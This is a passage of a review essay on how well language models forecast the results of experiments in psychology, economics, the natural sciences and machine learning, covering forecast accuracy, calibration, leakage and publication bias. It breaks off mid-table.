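Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to predict effect sizes directly rather than simulate participants. The effects came from one large experiment on anger at work, in which 7,665 people from 23 countries saw a man or a woman respond to a workplace incident with or without anger, then rated that person on six traits, such as competence, warmth and dominance. The models had to predict the effect of anger on each trait for each combination of the participant's gender and the target's gender, which made 24 effects.

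The data dated from 2021 and were still unpublished, and both models' training data ended in September 2021, so leakage is unlikely. The researchers did know the results when they wrote the prompt. To limit their influence, they committed to a single prompt, which they put to each model 50 times. They then averaged each group's forecasts:

| Forecasters | Correlation with real effects | Mean squared error |
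|---|---|---|
| 119 researchers | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Students, first group | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| Students, second group | 0.84 | 0.17 |

GPT-4 did about as well as the researchers. The first group of students had the highest correlation in the table, so they were good at predicting which effects would be larger. But they misjudged the sizes so badly that their squared error was larger than that of GPT-3.5, whose forecasts were almost unrelated to the real effects.

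Averaging made GPT-4 much more accurate. The median error of a single GPT-4 answer was 0.09, the same as for a single researcher, but the average of the 50 answers had an error of 0.03, about as good as the best single answer. An agent rewarded for its forecasts could get the same benefit by answering the question many times and reporting the average.

The 24 effects contain less information than their number suggests. Lippert and colleagues point out that gender made surprisingly little difference in the experiment, so the high correlations come mostly from differences between the six traits. Common sense is enough to guess that an angry colleague will seem less warm and more out of control. A forecaster who gave one number per trait and ignored gender would probably have done very well, even though the experiment was mainly meant to test whether people judge angry women differently from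 angry men. The researchers expected far more gender bias than the experiment found.

Simulations also seem to struggle with interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another, as it would if anger affected judgments of women differently from judgments of men. *The AI interviewer*, a paper on AI-led interviews, summarizes a study by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 simulated the participants in 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, and it distorted the effect sizes. New experiments are often meant to find interactions, because earlier work has already established the main effects.

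Lippert and colleagues also let students revise their forecasts using a GPT-4 chatbot or an internet search. The median error fell from 0.27 to 0.23 with the chatbot and from 0.30 to 0.28 with the search. Only the improvement with the chatbot was statistically significant, but the two improvements did not differ significantly.

### The direction of field experiments

Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, adapted BrainBench's approach to economics. They took 276 field experiments published in leading journals since 2000 and used Claude 3 Opus to extract each experiment's setting and conclusions. For every conclusion, such as "receiving housing vouchers reduces quarterly employment rates", Claude also wrote a reversed version and one with no relationship. OpenAI's GPT models then read the setting and chose among the three versions.

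GPT-4o chose correctly 78% of the time when the prompt asked it to first consider what would decide the answer, and 75% of the time without this step. The same step raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy from 66% to 76%. The BrainBench researchers had suspected that step-by-step reasoning would not help models predict neuroscience results, but it sometimes helps them predict results in economics.

Random guessing among three options is right 33% of the time. Published conclusions usually report an effect, so someone who ignored the "no relationship" option and flipped a coin between the other two would be right close to 50% of the time. GPT-4o made about 56% fewer errors than that coin-flipper would. Always choosing the direction the experimenters hoped for would be an even harder baseline to beat, since many published interventions work as intended.

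The study tested only the direction of effects. Chen and colleagues removed any numbers from the conclusions, so "job training increases income by 30%" became "job training increases income". The results therefore can't show whether the models would overestimate effects in the field, as GPT-4 did in surveys. Later studies of economics trials ask models directly for the size of the effect.

Chen and colleagues asked the model each question 20 times. It answered correctly nearly every time for 71% of the conclusions and almost never for 18%, so it was very consistent even when it was wrong. If a developer treated the share of runs that gave an answer as the model's probability for that answer, about one in five of its near-certain forecasts would be wrong. Repeating the question more often would not reduce this serious overconfidence.

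Accuracy was highest on papers from 2024, although GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against memorization, but the evidence is fairly weak because many of the 2024 articles may have circulated as working papers before the cutoff.

The paper's abstract says that experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas are especially hard to predict, but the statistical evidence for this is weak. Chen and colleagues had Claude label each conclusion's topics and whether its sentiment was positive or negative, then tested whether the labels predicted accuracy. Topics had significant effects only in combination with sentiment. For example, some models did better on conclusions about ethnicity when these were positive. For GPT-4o with the reasoning step, the setup that reached 78%, all the labels together explained under 2% of the variation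 in accuracy, which could easily be due to chance.

### Realistic answers and correct effects

Developers can also train a model to imitate participants. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues assembled SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments, and used it to train Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. On experiments left out of training, the trained model's answers matched the distribution of human answers better than the original model's did, by 26% according to the preprint and 36% according to the conference version. The preprint also reports that the trained model beat GPT-4o by 13%. When the training data included some conditions of an experiment, the match on its remaining conditions improved by 71%.

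These figures describe how closely simulated answers resemble human answers. High agreement can mean little if a simple guessing rule would agree as often. *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes*, an article in the Brazilian magazine Revista Bula, reports on a September 2026 study in which 27 models predicted how 1,511 Serbian adults would react to social media posts. The models matched the real reactions 70.7% of the time on average, while always guessing the most common reaction would have scored about 79.3%.

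A treatment effect is also a different quantity from an answer, because it is the difference between two averages. Consider two invented simulators of the fuel-tax experiment:

| | Average with neutral text | Average with message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real participants | 50 | 53 | 3 |
| Simulator A | 51 | 51 | 0 |
| Simulator B | 62 | 65 | 3 |

Simulator A's averages are never more than 2 points off, but it misses the effect entirely. Simulator B overstates support for the tax by 12 points in both conditions, so the error cancels out and it gets the effect exactly right. Anyone choosing between them by how human their answers look would pick A, even though B is better at predicting the effect.

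Li and Ji tested whether this happens in practice. They used an experiment on climate attitudes in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 interventions or none. They had three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) simulate every participant. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and how many trees a participant earned through a work task, all on scales from 0 to 100.

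The models' answers differed from the real participants' answers by 24 to 26 points on average, and two ordinary regressions using the same information about each person were off by 23 to 24 points. But the models' estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points, twice the regressions' error of 4.3 to 4.4. Two methods can therefore predict individual answers almost equally well while one gets the effects much more wrong. This doesn't show that a simple method could have forecast the effects, because the regressions had learned from real participants' answers, which a forecaster would not have before the experiment.

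Selecting prompts for realism made the predicted treatment effects less accurate. Adding the real answers of six similar participants to the prompt produced the most realistic answers for all three models, but it increased the error in the treatment effect in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Claude's error for tree planting rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Having the model work out a person's values and beliefs before answering reduced the effect error in eight of the nine combinations, but a researcher who judged prompts by realism alone would not reliably have chosen that prompt.

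Across countries, the correlation between a simulation's errors in individual answers and its errors in treatment effects was only 0.10. Sampling noise probably makes this number understate the true relationship, because each country averaged only about 80 people per condition. If individual answers have an SD of 25 points, the measured effect in one country has a standard error of about 4 points, and even a perfect forecast of the true effect would differ from the measured one by about 3 points on average. But this noise can't explain why choosing the prompt that gave more realistic answers made the predicted effects so much less accurate.

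The models did worst on behaviour. The correlation between believing in climate change and planting trees was 0.11 among real participants and 0.39 among those simulated by GPT-4o-mini, rising to 0.75 with the values-and-beliefs prompt. The models seem to simulate people who act on what they say they believe. When Li and Ji rewrote three of the interventions to argue the opposite case, the predicted effects on attitudes generally moved in the expected direction, but those on tree planting followed no consistent pattern.

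This criticism does not undermine the *Nature* results, because that study compared predicted effects with real effects and did not rely on realism. The two studies also agree more than their titles suggest. Li and Ji measured the size of the errors, and a model that doubles every effect does badly on that measure even if it ranks the effects perfectly. Their finding that behaviour is harder to simulate than attitudes fits the lower correlations in megastudies with field experiments. Li and Ji also covered only climate topics and used small, cheap models, so a frontier model might do better on the same data.

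The criticism applies to SocSci210's headline figures and to any company that promotes simulated customers by citing their realistic survey answers. A model trained on SocSci210 may well also predict effects better, but we can only know by comparing its predictions with real effects.

Li and Ji recommend using simulated effects to screen ideas before testing them on people. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, also consider simulated answers too unreliable to replace participants, and study ways of combining the two. In one common approach, researchers simulate a large sample, then correct the result using a smaller sample of real people. Suppose the simulation predicts an effect of 6 points for the large sample, but overestimates the effect among the real participants by 3 points. The corrected estimate is then 3 points. This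 correction removes the model's bias, and if the model's predictions are good, the estimate is more precise than one based on the real data alone.

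## Forecasting economics trials from preregistrations

Economists often preregister their trials. If a model forecasts a trial's results from the registered plan alone, and the results come out after the model's training cutoff, it is in nearly the same position as an AI research agent forecasting its own study. The plan predates the results, unlike the abstracts in BrainBench. The main difference is that an agent would be forecasting the results of a plan it wrote itself, while economists choose these trials.

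Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, ran this test on six models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### From registry entry to forecast

The plans came from the American Economic Association's registry of randomized trials and from the Open Science Framework, a site where researchers in many fields post their plans. Some entries included a pre-analysis plan, a longer document that describes the statistics in detail. Vivalt searched for studies whose first public results appeared in 2026 and found 100 candidates, 39 of which had detailed enough plans and no sign of earlier findings. All but two of the 39 were randomized, and their subjects ranged from AI tutoring in schools to savings in Kenya and newspaper subscriptions during a Brazilian election.

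Claude Opus 5 read each plan, without the finished paper, and proposed forecasting questions, which GPT-6 Astra then checked for duplicates and unclear units. One question asked how much eight treatment groups in a pricing trial, taken together, would change the probability that a visitor bought something from a shop. Vivalt then extracted the numbers from the finished papers and paired each question with the closest result. Most questions dropped out along the way:

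| Stage | Questions left | Papers left |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed from the plans | 14,103 | 39 |
| Matched to a number in the paper | 5,307 | 39 |
| Convertible to standard deviations (SD) | 3,171 | 39 |
| About a treatment effect | 3,068 | 39 |
| Close enough match for the main analysis | 1,459 | 36 |

Yes-or-no outcomes have an SD too. If 10% of a shop's visitors normally buy something, the SD is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.30, so a rise of 3 percentage points is an effect of 0.10 SD.

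Each model received the plan and the questions, with no web search or other tools. It gave its mean forecast of the effect, along with quantiles, which are values that the result has a stated chance of falling below. The prompt instructed it to account for both chance variation in the trial and uncertainty about the intervention. Each model forecast results only from papers released after its stated cutoff. For GPT-6 Astra, whose cutoff was 30 April 2026, this left 862 questions from 21 papers.

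### Errors compared with two trivial forecasters

Vivalt averaged the squared errors within each paper and then across papers, so every paper counted equally. One trivial forecaster always predicted zero. The other predicted, for each paper, the mean effect in all the other papers. On the papers released since May, the results were:

| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Skill relative to zero | Skill relative to other papers' mean |
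|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 47% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 | 44% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 | 44% | 35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 | 42% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 | 41% | 32% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 25% | 14% |
| Mean of the other papers | 0.0348 | 13% | 0% |
| Always zero | 0.0400 | 0% | −15% |

For GPT-6 Astra, the skill figures come from

$$1-\frac{0.0213}{0.0400}=47\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-\frac{0.0213}{0.0348}=39\%$$

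These forecasts beat both trivial rules without any correction, unlike GPT-4's inflated predictions for survey experiments. One of the rules, the mean of the other papers, even had an advantage because it uses results that nobody had at the time of the forecast.

Newer models were not much more accurate than older ones. Apart from GPT-5.1, every model's error was within about 10% of GPT-6 Astra's, and Vivalt notes that the differences between models are not always statistically significant.

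The skill figures depend heavily on which papers are in the sample. On all 36 papers from January onwards, Claude Opus 4.6 had a skill of 62% relative to predicting zero. Without the four January papers, its skill falls to 39%. Those four reported unusually large effects, and one has "Massive Learning Gains" in its title. The averages imply that always predicting zero had an error of about 0.34 on those papers, compared with about 0.03 for Claude Opus 4.6. Correctly predicting one unusually large effect can therefore raise a forecaster's skill more than refining dozens of forecasts of small effects.

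A well-read economist would start from similar past trials rather than from zero. To imitate this, Vivalt took an earlier collection of studies covering 47 combinations of intervention and outcome, such as the effect of cash transfers on school enrolment, and predicted each study from the others. The error was 0.095, more than four times GPT-6 Astra's. But the older studies had larger effects, which make large errors more likely. Rescaling them to match the papers from May onwards reduced the error to 0.035. All six models still had lower errors, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

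### How much of the error is noise

A trial measures an effect in a limited sample of people, so its result differs from the true effect by chance. Write *τ* for the true effect and *e* for the chance part, so that the reported effect is *τ* + *e*. The chance part averages zero, and its variance is the square of the standard error (SE) that papers report. A forecaster who commits to *f* before anyone collects data can't know *e*, so the expected squared error is

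$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-\tau-e)^2\big]=(f-\tau)^2+\text{SE}^2$$

Even someone who knew the true effect would have an expected error of SE². In a simple trial with *n* people in each of two groups, and with effects measured in standard deviations, SE² is about 2/*n*. It is 0.002 with 1,000 people per group but 0.02 with 100, which is almost as large as GPT-6 Astra's average error.

Standard errors were available for 538 of the 862 questions, from 19 papers. Vivalt subtracted SE² from the squared errors on these questions:

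| Forecaster | Error against reported effects | Error after removing noise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0236 | 0.0145 |
| Mean of the other papers | 0.0414 | 0.0323 |
| Always zero | 0.0474 | 0.0383 |

Nearly two fifths of GPT-6 Astra's error (0.0091) comes from noise, which no forecaster could have predicted. Subtracting this amount from both its error and the trivial forecasters' errors raises GPT-6 Astra's skill from 50% to 62% relative to predicting zero, and from 43% to 55% relative to predicting the other papers' mean. Without this correction, a forecaster who knew every true effect would have reached a skill of only about 81% relative to predicting zero.

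Vivalt asks what economists gain from running trials whose results models can already forecast so well, and suggests more ambitious projects. By the corrected figures, though, economists still have quite a lot to learn from these trials. Taking the square roots of those figures gives a typical miss of 0.12 SD for GPT-6 Astra, compared with a typical true effect of about 0.20 SD. A few papers with large misses account for much of that error. The median miss across all 862 questions, noise included, was only 0.053 SD.

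Noise also complicates a forecast-based reward. Two agents with equally good judgment would earn different average rewards if one ran small experiments and the other ran large ones, and the reward for the agent running small experiments would vary more from one experiment to the next. Developers could correct the average by subtracting the squared standard error, as Vivalt did, but the extra variation would remain.

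### Were the models calibrated?

The forecasts were only slightly too spread out. Among the papers released since May, when GPT-6 Astra's forecast was 0.10 SD higher, the reported effect was about 0.086 SD higher on average, so shrinking its forecasts by about a seventh would have fitted the results best. The figures for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 were similar. These forecasts might be less inflated than GPT-4's because Vivalt's models were asked for effects directly instead of simulating participants, or because they are much newer. The study didn't also have them simulate participants, so we can't separate the two explanations.

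The quantiles show whether the models expressed the right amount of uncertainty. A calibrated forecaster's range from the 10th to the 90th percentile should contain the result 80% of the time. Five of the models had ranges that contained it between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from 80%. GPT-5.1's ranges were too narrow and contained only 65.3% of the results.

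A forecaster who knew nothing about the particular trial could achieve about 80% coverage by giving the same wide range every time, based on the spread of past effects. The models, unlike this forecaster, could tell hard questions from easy ones to some extent, since their errors tended to be larger when they gave wider ranges. Some of this ability may come from reading the planned sample size, because small trials give noisier results. Vivalt's data can't be used to separate that from doubt about the intervention itself.

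GPT-6 Astra's forecasts changed by only 0.011 SD on average between two identical runs, and its overall error hardly changed. An agent built on a current model would therefore probably gain little from averaging repeated answers, although averaging 50 answers made GPT-4 much more accurate when it forecast the experiment on anger at work. Two alternative prompts, one asking for similar past studies and the other for several scenarios, did not consistently help.

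### Few papers, lost questions and possible leakage

The 862 questions come from only 21 papers, and results within one trial tend to be correlated, so the effective sample is much smaller than 862. A Brazilian trial of newspaper subscriptions and an audit of nursing home admissions together supply 594 of the questions. Weighting every paper equally stops these two from dominating, but it gives each of the four papers with a single question as much weight as the Brazilian trial, which has 319. If every question is weighted equally instead, GPT-6 Astra's skill is about 36% relative to either trivial forecaster. When Vivalt left out one paper at a time, GPT-6 Astra's error stayed between 0.018 and 0.022.

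The plans for both of those large papers described a pilot, a small trial run before the main one. The nursing home plan reported racial differences of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points in the pilot's response rates, which is a strong hint about the main result. But excluding the three papers whose plans included pilot findings barely changed GPT-6 Astra's skill, which was then 48% relative to zero and 39% relative to the other papers' mean. An AI research agent would often have pilot results too, so it is realistic for some plans to include them.

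About nine in ten of the original questions were dropped before the main analysis, mostly because Vivalt could not link them to a unique number in the paper. The reviewers who judged the matches could not see the forecasts, so they could not favour questions that the models had answered well. Any bad matches that remained would make the forecasts look worse than they were. Missing results may make the forecasts look better than they were, because if economists tend to leave out outcomes that showed no effect, the sample lacks the questions on which predicting zero does best. Checking the published papers cannot recover those questions.

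Vivalt also chose studies with detailed plans, which may be the easiest to forecast. Models tended to do better on trials with longer plans, though this relationship varied in strength between models and types of plan. Longer plans may help by giving a model more information, but economists may also write more about interventions they already understand well. Comparing forecasts from full and shortened versions of the same plan would separate these explanations.

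Leakage is the most serious threat, because GPT-6 Astra's test period starts the day after its stated cutoff. Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures of results in talks, abstracts, CVs and news reports, and excluded any paper that had one. Vivalt also asked the models whether they remembered a result, and they answered yes for some of the excluded papers but for none of the 39 that remained. Vivalt then removed each model's most accurately forecast papers, since leaked results should be among them. Even with about half the papers gone, every model's forecasts were more accurate than using the mean of the remaining papers as the forecast.

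Claude Opus 4.6's results may be better evidence against leakage. Its training data ended in August 2025, nine months before the first of the papers released since May, yet its error was only about 6% higher than GPT-6 Astra's. If leakage explained much of GPT-6 Astra's success, the gap should have been larger. Two of the trials, on antitrust policy and property tax appeals, entered the registry only in May 2026.

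A subtler problem is that economists can revise a registered plan after seeing some data. The plan for one trial of an AI tutor, dated May 2026, contained tables of pupils' use of the software. Vivalt removed the tables before the plan went to the models, but any changes that early data may have prompted in the rest of the plan would remain.

### How well people forecast trials

Vivalt collected no human forecasts of these trials. The nearest comparison comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers invite people to predict the results of their studies. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed all 100 projects posted there from 2020 to 2024. The data include 53,298 forecasts and results for 66 of the projects.

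People overestimated treatment effects on average, but the average forecast was still quite predictive of the actual effect. Academics did better than other forecasters, but expertise in the study's own field made no difference. More confident people were less accurate, whereas the models' errors were larger when they gave wider ranges. The two tests differ somewhat, because DellaVigna and Vivalt compared confident people with less confident people, while Vivalt compared questions on which the same model was more or less sure. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking people's forecasts and giving more weight to forecasters with a good record.

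A prediction of zero is hard to beat. In *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022), 237 behavioural scientists estimated the effects of trials run by two large American "nudge units", teams that test small changes in how governments communicate with the public. Each scientist judged 14 trials drawn at random from a set of 126. Simple rules, including the rule that an intervention has no effect, did at least as well as the scientists. By comparison, a skill of 47% relative to zero is impressive, but the trials and methods differ too much to rank models and people directly.

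### Why published papers make directions look easy to predict

BrainBench and the study of field experiments by Chen and colleagues both tested how well models predict published findings, mostly their direction, which publication makes easier to guess.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compares ordinary psychology papers with registered reports, a format in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. The data supported each paper's first hypothesis in 96% of 152 ordinary papers but in only 44% of 71 registered reports. If scientists ran 100 studies and published all 44 that confirmed the hypothesis, 54 of the 56 failures would have to stay unpublished for the published success rate to reach 96%.

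Besides hiding failures, researchers can achieve high success rates by trying several analyses until one works, or by writing the hypothesis after seeing the result. Scheel points out in *Positive result rates in psychology* that such high rates are at odds with psychology's low statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect that really exists. If that chance were 50%, about half the studies would fail even if every hypothesis were true.

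The rate varies a lot with the field and with how one counts:

| Hypotheses counted | Share confirmed | Brier score of always stating that share |
|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis, ordinary psychology papers | 96% | 0.04 |
| Papers from 20 disciplines, full or partial support | 84% | 0.13 |
| All hypotheses, preregistered psychology studies | 69% | 0.21 |
| All results, similar studies without preregistration | 68% | 0.22 |
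| Sports science papers that stated a hypothesis | 55.5% | 0.25 |
| First hypothesis, registered reports in psychology | 44% | 0.25 |

The 84% comes from 2,434 papers examined in Fanelli's *“Positive” Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences* (2010), and the sports science figure comes from 1,206 papers in *The Uptake of Preregistration* (2026). The rows at 68% and 69% come from *Preregistration in practice* (2023), in which van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. They expected the preregistered studies to confirm fewer hypotheses but found no difference. Their sample did not include registered reports, and they note that under ordinary preregistration journals can still reject a study because of its results. They also counted minor hypotheses, which probably explains why their figure for ordinary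 papers is so far below 96%.

This filter makes the direction of published results easier to predict. Suppose an intervention has a true effect of 0.10 SD, and many teams each test it on two groups of 100 people. The standard error is 0.14 SD, so the measured effect is in the right direction in 76% of the trials. Now suppose journals publish only statistically significant results, which here means a measured effect of at least 0.28 SD in either direction. About 10.5% of the trials are significant in the right direction and 0.4% in the wrong one, so the direction is right in over 96% of the published papers. Anyone who can guess what the researchers were hoping for, which is usually easy with a job-training scheme or a reading programme, will look like an excellent forecaster. Published effects in the right direction will also be at least about 2.8 times the true effect, so people and models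 that learn from journals may predict effects that are too large.

This filter still partly affects Vivalt's sample, because a trial with disappointing results may never become a paper. But most of the papers were working papers, which economists circulate before a journal accepts them. Guessing the direction of an effect also improves the score only a little. Vivalt recoded the outcomes so that positive always meant better, then predicted the other papers' mean benefit for every question. The error on papers released since May was still 0.035, far above GPT-6 Astra's 0.021.

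Journals don't screen an AI research agent's own experiments, and in Kanke's study only a fifth of the events that GPT-6 Astra proposed and forecast occurred. If an agent had learned from journals to give every experiment a 90% chance of success, its Brier score would be 0.41 on experiments that succeed half the time, compared with 0.25 for always saying 0.5. Training it on its forecasts would improve its score a lot early on, but most of that improvement could come from learning that experiments often fail.

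## Expert-written prediction tasks in the natural sciences and machine learning

Economists can express almost any trial's result in standard deviations, so Vivalt could score hundreds of questions with one formula. Physics, chemistry and biology have no common unit. One experiment produces an X-ray spectrum and another a count of monkeys at a puzzle box, so someone who knows the field has to write each question and decide which answers count as right. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) recruited experts to do this for 405 experiments. The work took 7,380 hours and cost $336,000. Most of the research team works at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers.

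### From a paper to a prediction task

The experts chose papers that first appeared after 31 March 2025 and left out simulations and pure theory. Half of the papers are in biology, a quarter in physics and a quarter in chemistry. For each paper, the experts wrote the set-up, the measurements, a question about the outcome, the right answer, and background facts that would help predict the outcome. About 40% of the questions are multiple choice, 32% are free-form and 28% are numerical.

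One of the biology tasks concerns two kinds of capuchin monkey. Researchers put pieces of apple in a small area and counted how many animals fed there together, as a measure of social tolerance. They also gave the monkeys puzzle boxes that took one to three steps to open. The question offers four outcomes:

- The two species are equally tolerant and equally good at the puzzles.
- White-faced capuchins come out higher on both measures.
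- White-faced capuchins come out lower on both measures.
- White-faced capuchins are more tolerant but worse at the puzzles.

The third answer is right. Someone who knows that brown capuchins are the better-known tool users can probably rule out the first two. The experts wrote, as background, that brown capuchins tolerate others close by while foraging, which counts against the fourth, so in this case the background nearly reveals the answer.

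### What the models and experts scored

Fifteen models took the test with web search switched off. A separate group of experts, about three quarters of them with doctorates, answered the same questions.

| Forecaster | Accuracy | Accuracy with the experts' background facts | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3% | 27.3% | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.1% | 27.3% | 3.3 |
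| GPT-5.2 | 20.6% | 22.8% | 3.6 |
| Human experts | 20.2% | 21.0% | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 16.6% | 20.3% | 4.7 |
| Random choice, all other answers wrong | about 10–13% | about 10–13% | – |

The last row is a rough baseline that picks an option at random on the multiple-choice questions, which have three or four options, and gets everything else wrong. Gemini 3 Pro made only 14% to 17% fewer errors than this baseline, and the experts made 8% to 11% fewer. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over the experts amounts to about 20 questions out of 405, which could be luck.

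The experts may also have been a weaker comparison than their degrees suggest. Sehwag and colleagues matched people to subfields, but they list zoology among the specialties of those who answered questions on laser optics and quantum physics. The experts got only 9% of the chemistry questions right, compared with 26% in physics.

Adding the background facts to the prompt raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. Some of this gain may come from hints, as in the capuchin task, because the people who chose the facts knew the results. Most models were more accurate with the full list than with one that left out facts the models had already learned. This suggests that a reminder of which facts matter can help even when a model has already learned them.

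Models were less good at choosing the background facts themselves, and most were less accurate with background they had written than with none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 23% with no background, 27% with the experts' background and 19% with its own. The exceptions were the two top scorers, Gemini 3 Pro, whose score barely changed, and Claude Opus 4.5, whose score rose by 2 points.

Scale AI's *SciPredict* leaderboard lists only the original 15 models, the newest from December 2025. None of the six models in Vivalt's economics study is among them, so the low scores may not describe current models. As with BrainBench, rerunning the test on newer models would require new questions. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, may already have seen some of the answers in training, because at least two of the published examples come from papers published in May 2025. But such leakage would raise the scores,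 so it can't explain the low results.

### How the question format changes the score

Models chose the true abstract 81% of the time on BrainBench, while no model reached 30% on SciPredict. Much of this gap could come from differences in question format.

The number of options matters even if a forecaster's knowledge stays the same. Suppose a model gives every possible outcome a plausibility score. The scores vary randomly with an SD of 1, and the true outcome's score is higher than the others by *d* on average. If the model picks the highest score out of *m* options, its chance of being right is

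$$P_m=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\varphi(x-d)\,\Phi(x)^{m-1}\,dx$$

where *φ* is the normal curve and *Φ*(*x*) is the chance that a false option scores below *x*. A *d* of 1.24 gives BrainBench's 81% with two options. The same forecaster would then score:

| Options | Guessing | This forecaster | Skill relative to guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 81% | 62% |
| 3 | 33% | 70% | 55% |
| 4 | 25% | 63% | 50% |

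Free-form answers are harder still because the model has to come up with the outcome itself. In one task, researchers stimulate or silence dopamine signals to two parts of the amygdala while mice unlearn a fear. The marking guide lists seven findings, such as faster unlearning when researchers stimulate the signals to one part. A judge model marks the whole answer right or wrong. If an answer had to include all seven findings, a model with an independent 80% chance of getting each one would pass only 21% of the time.

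For numerical questions, the score depends on how wide a range the experts accept. One task is to predict how far the output of a light modulator drifts, and the accepted answers run from 7.2 to 8.8 decibels, 10% either side of 8. Another is to predict how quickly charge rearranges in a light-driven electrode, and the accepted answers run from 0.0002 to 0.0042 seconds, a 21-fold range. Scoring the economics forecasts this way could make them look poor. GPT-6 Astra's median miss on those trials was 0.053 SD. For a reported effect of 0.20 SD, a 10% margin would accept only 0.18 to 0.22 SD, so a miss of that size would count as wrong.

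Accuracy was generally highest on multiple-choice questions, lower on free-form questions and lowest on numerical ones. The formats covered different experiments, so Sehwag and colleagues rewrote the multiple-choice questions as free-form ones to compare the two formats on the same experiments. Accuracy fell for nearly every model, which is direct evidence that seeing the possible outcomes helps.

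The answer options can also contain clues. One physics question is about shock waves in hot, compressed copper, and three of its four options start with the statement that the shocks were highly planar. Someone who knows nothing about copper could guess from this that the shocks were highly planar.

Format is only part of the explanation, because reviewers also checked that the questions were suitably difficult and that the wrong options were plausible. The 20% average therefore doesn't measure how predictable a typical experiment is. Neither SciPredict's average nor BrainBench's is a good basis for estimating the reward an agent would get for forecasting single yes-or-no events.

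### Why the models' self-ratings failed

Models and experts also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence on each question, its difficulty, and how feasible it was to predict the outcome without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave.

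The experts' ratings are impressive, but the experts identified only a limited number of easy questions. They answered 82 of the 405 questions correctly, so at 80% accuracy the top group can contain at most about a quarter of the questions. The experts may also have had help that the models lacked. In a published example about particle collisions, the expert rated the question very feasible and cited figures from earlier papers to support an answer of 0.4, within the accepted range of 0.25 to 0.40. At least this expert seems to have consulted the literature, and finding a close precedent would make someone both more confident and more accurate.

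Models were more accurate on the questions that experts rated as feasible, so some questions were more predictable for the models too, but the models' own ratings did not identify them. The average ratings also seem to reflect how each model uses the scale. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had similar accuracy, but their average confidence was 4.4 and 3.3. Qwen 3 235B was the most confident model in the table above and the least accurate.

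This seems to conflict with the economics results, where five of six models gave 80% ranges that contained the result about 80% of the time. The difference may be because the two studies measured different things. A model can achieve good coverage without knowing which of its forecasts are better. A rating from 1 to 5 has no defined probability, so it can only be tested by checking whether accuracy rises with the rating. However, the economics models did have some ability to tell hard questions from easy ones.

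The fields differ too. Most economics trials have modest effects, and the models had long plans to read, whereas SciPredict covers topics as different as catalysts and monkeys. The age of the models could also matter, since GPT-5.1, the only economics model with poor coverage, dates from about the same time as SciPredict's newest models. Asking current models for 80% ranges on SciPredict's roughly 113 numerical questions would help separate these explanations.

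### Picking the better of two machine-learning ideas

AI research agents mostly work on machine learning, where experiments run on computers and usually produce a benchmark score. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) collects pairs of methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety training. A language model reads a summary of each method, without results, and predicts which one scored better on more benchmarks. Wen and colleagues consider BrainBench easier, because even a small model scores over 80% at choosing between two abstracts that differ only in the result.

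Further training on 6,000 older pairs raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from about 52% to 77% on 1,585 test pairs in which at least one idea appeared after the model's training cutoff. Training GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning first did not help, and the much older GPT-3.5 improved only from 45% to 54%.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) introduced a larger set of 11,488 pairs, built from 724 leaderboards, which are public tables that rank methods by benchmark score. After training on most of these pairs, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 77.1% on the rest. GPT-5 scored 61.1% without this training.

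Both studies showed the model each pair twice, in opposite orders, and counted it as correct only if the model chose the better idea both times. This makes the trivial baseline less obvious than it looks:

| Rule | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Always choose the first idea | 0% |
| Flip a coin each time | 25% |
| Flip a coin once per pair and keep the answer | 50% |

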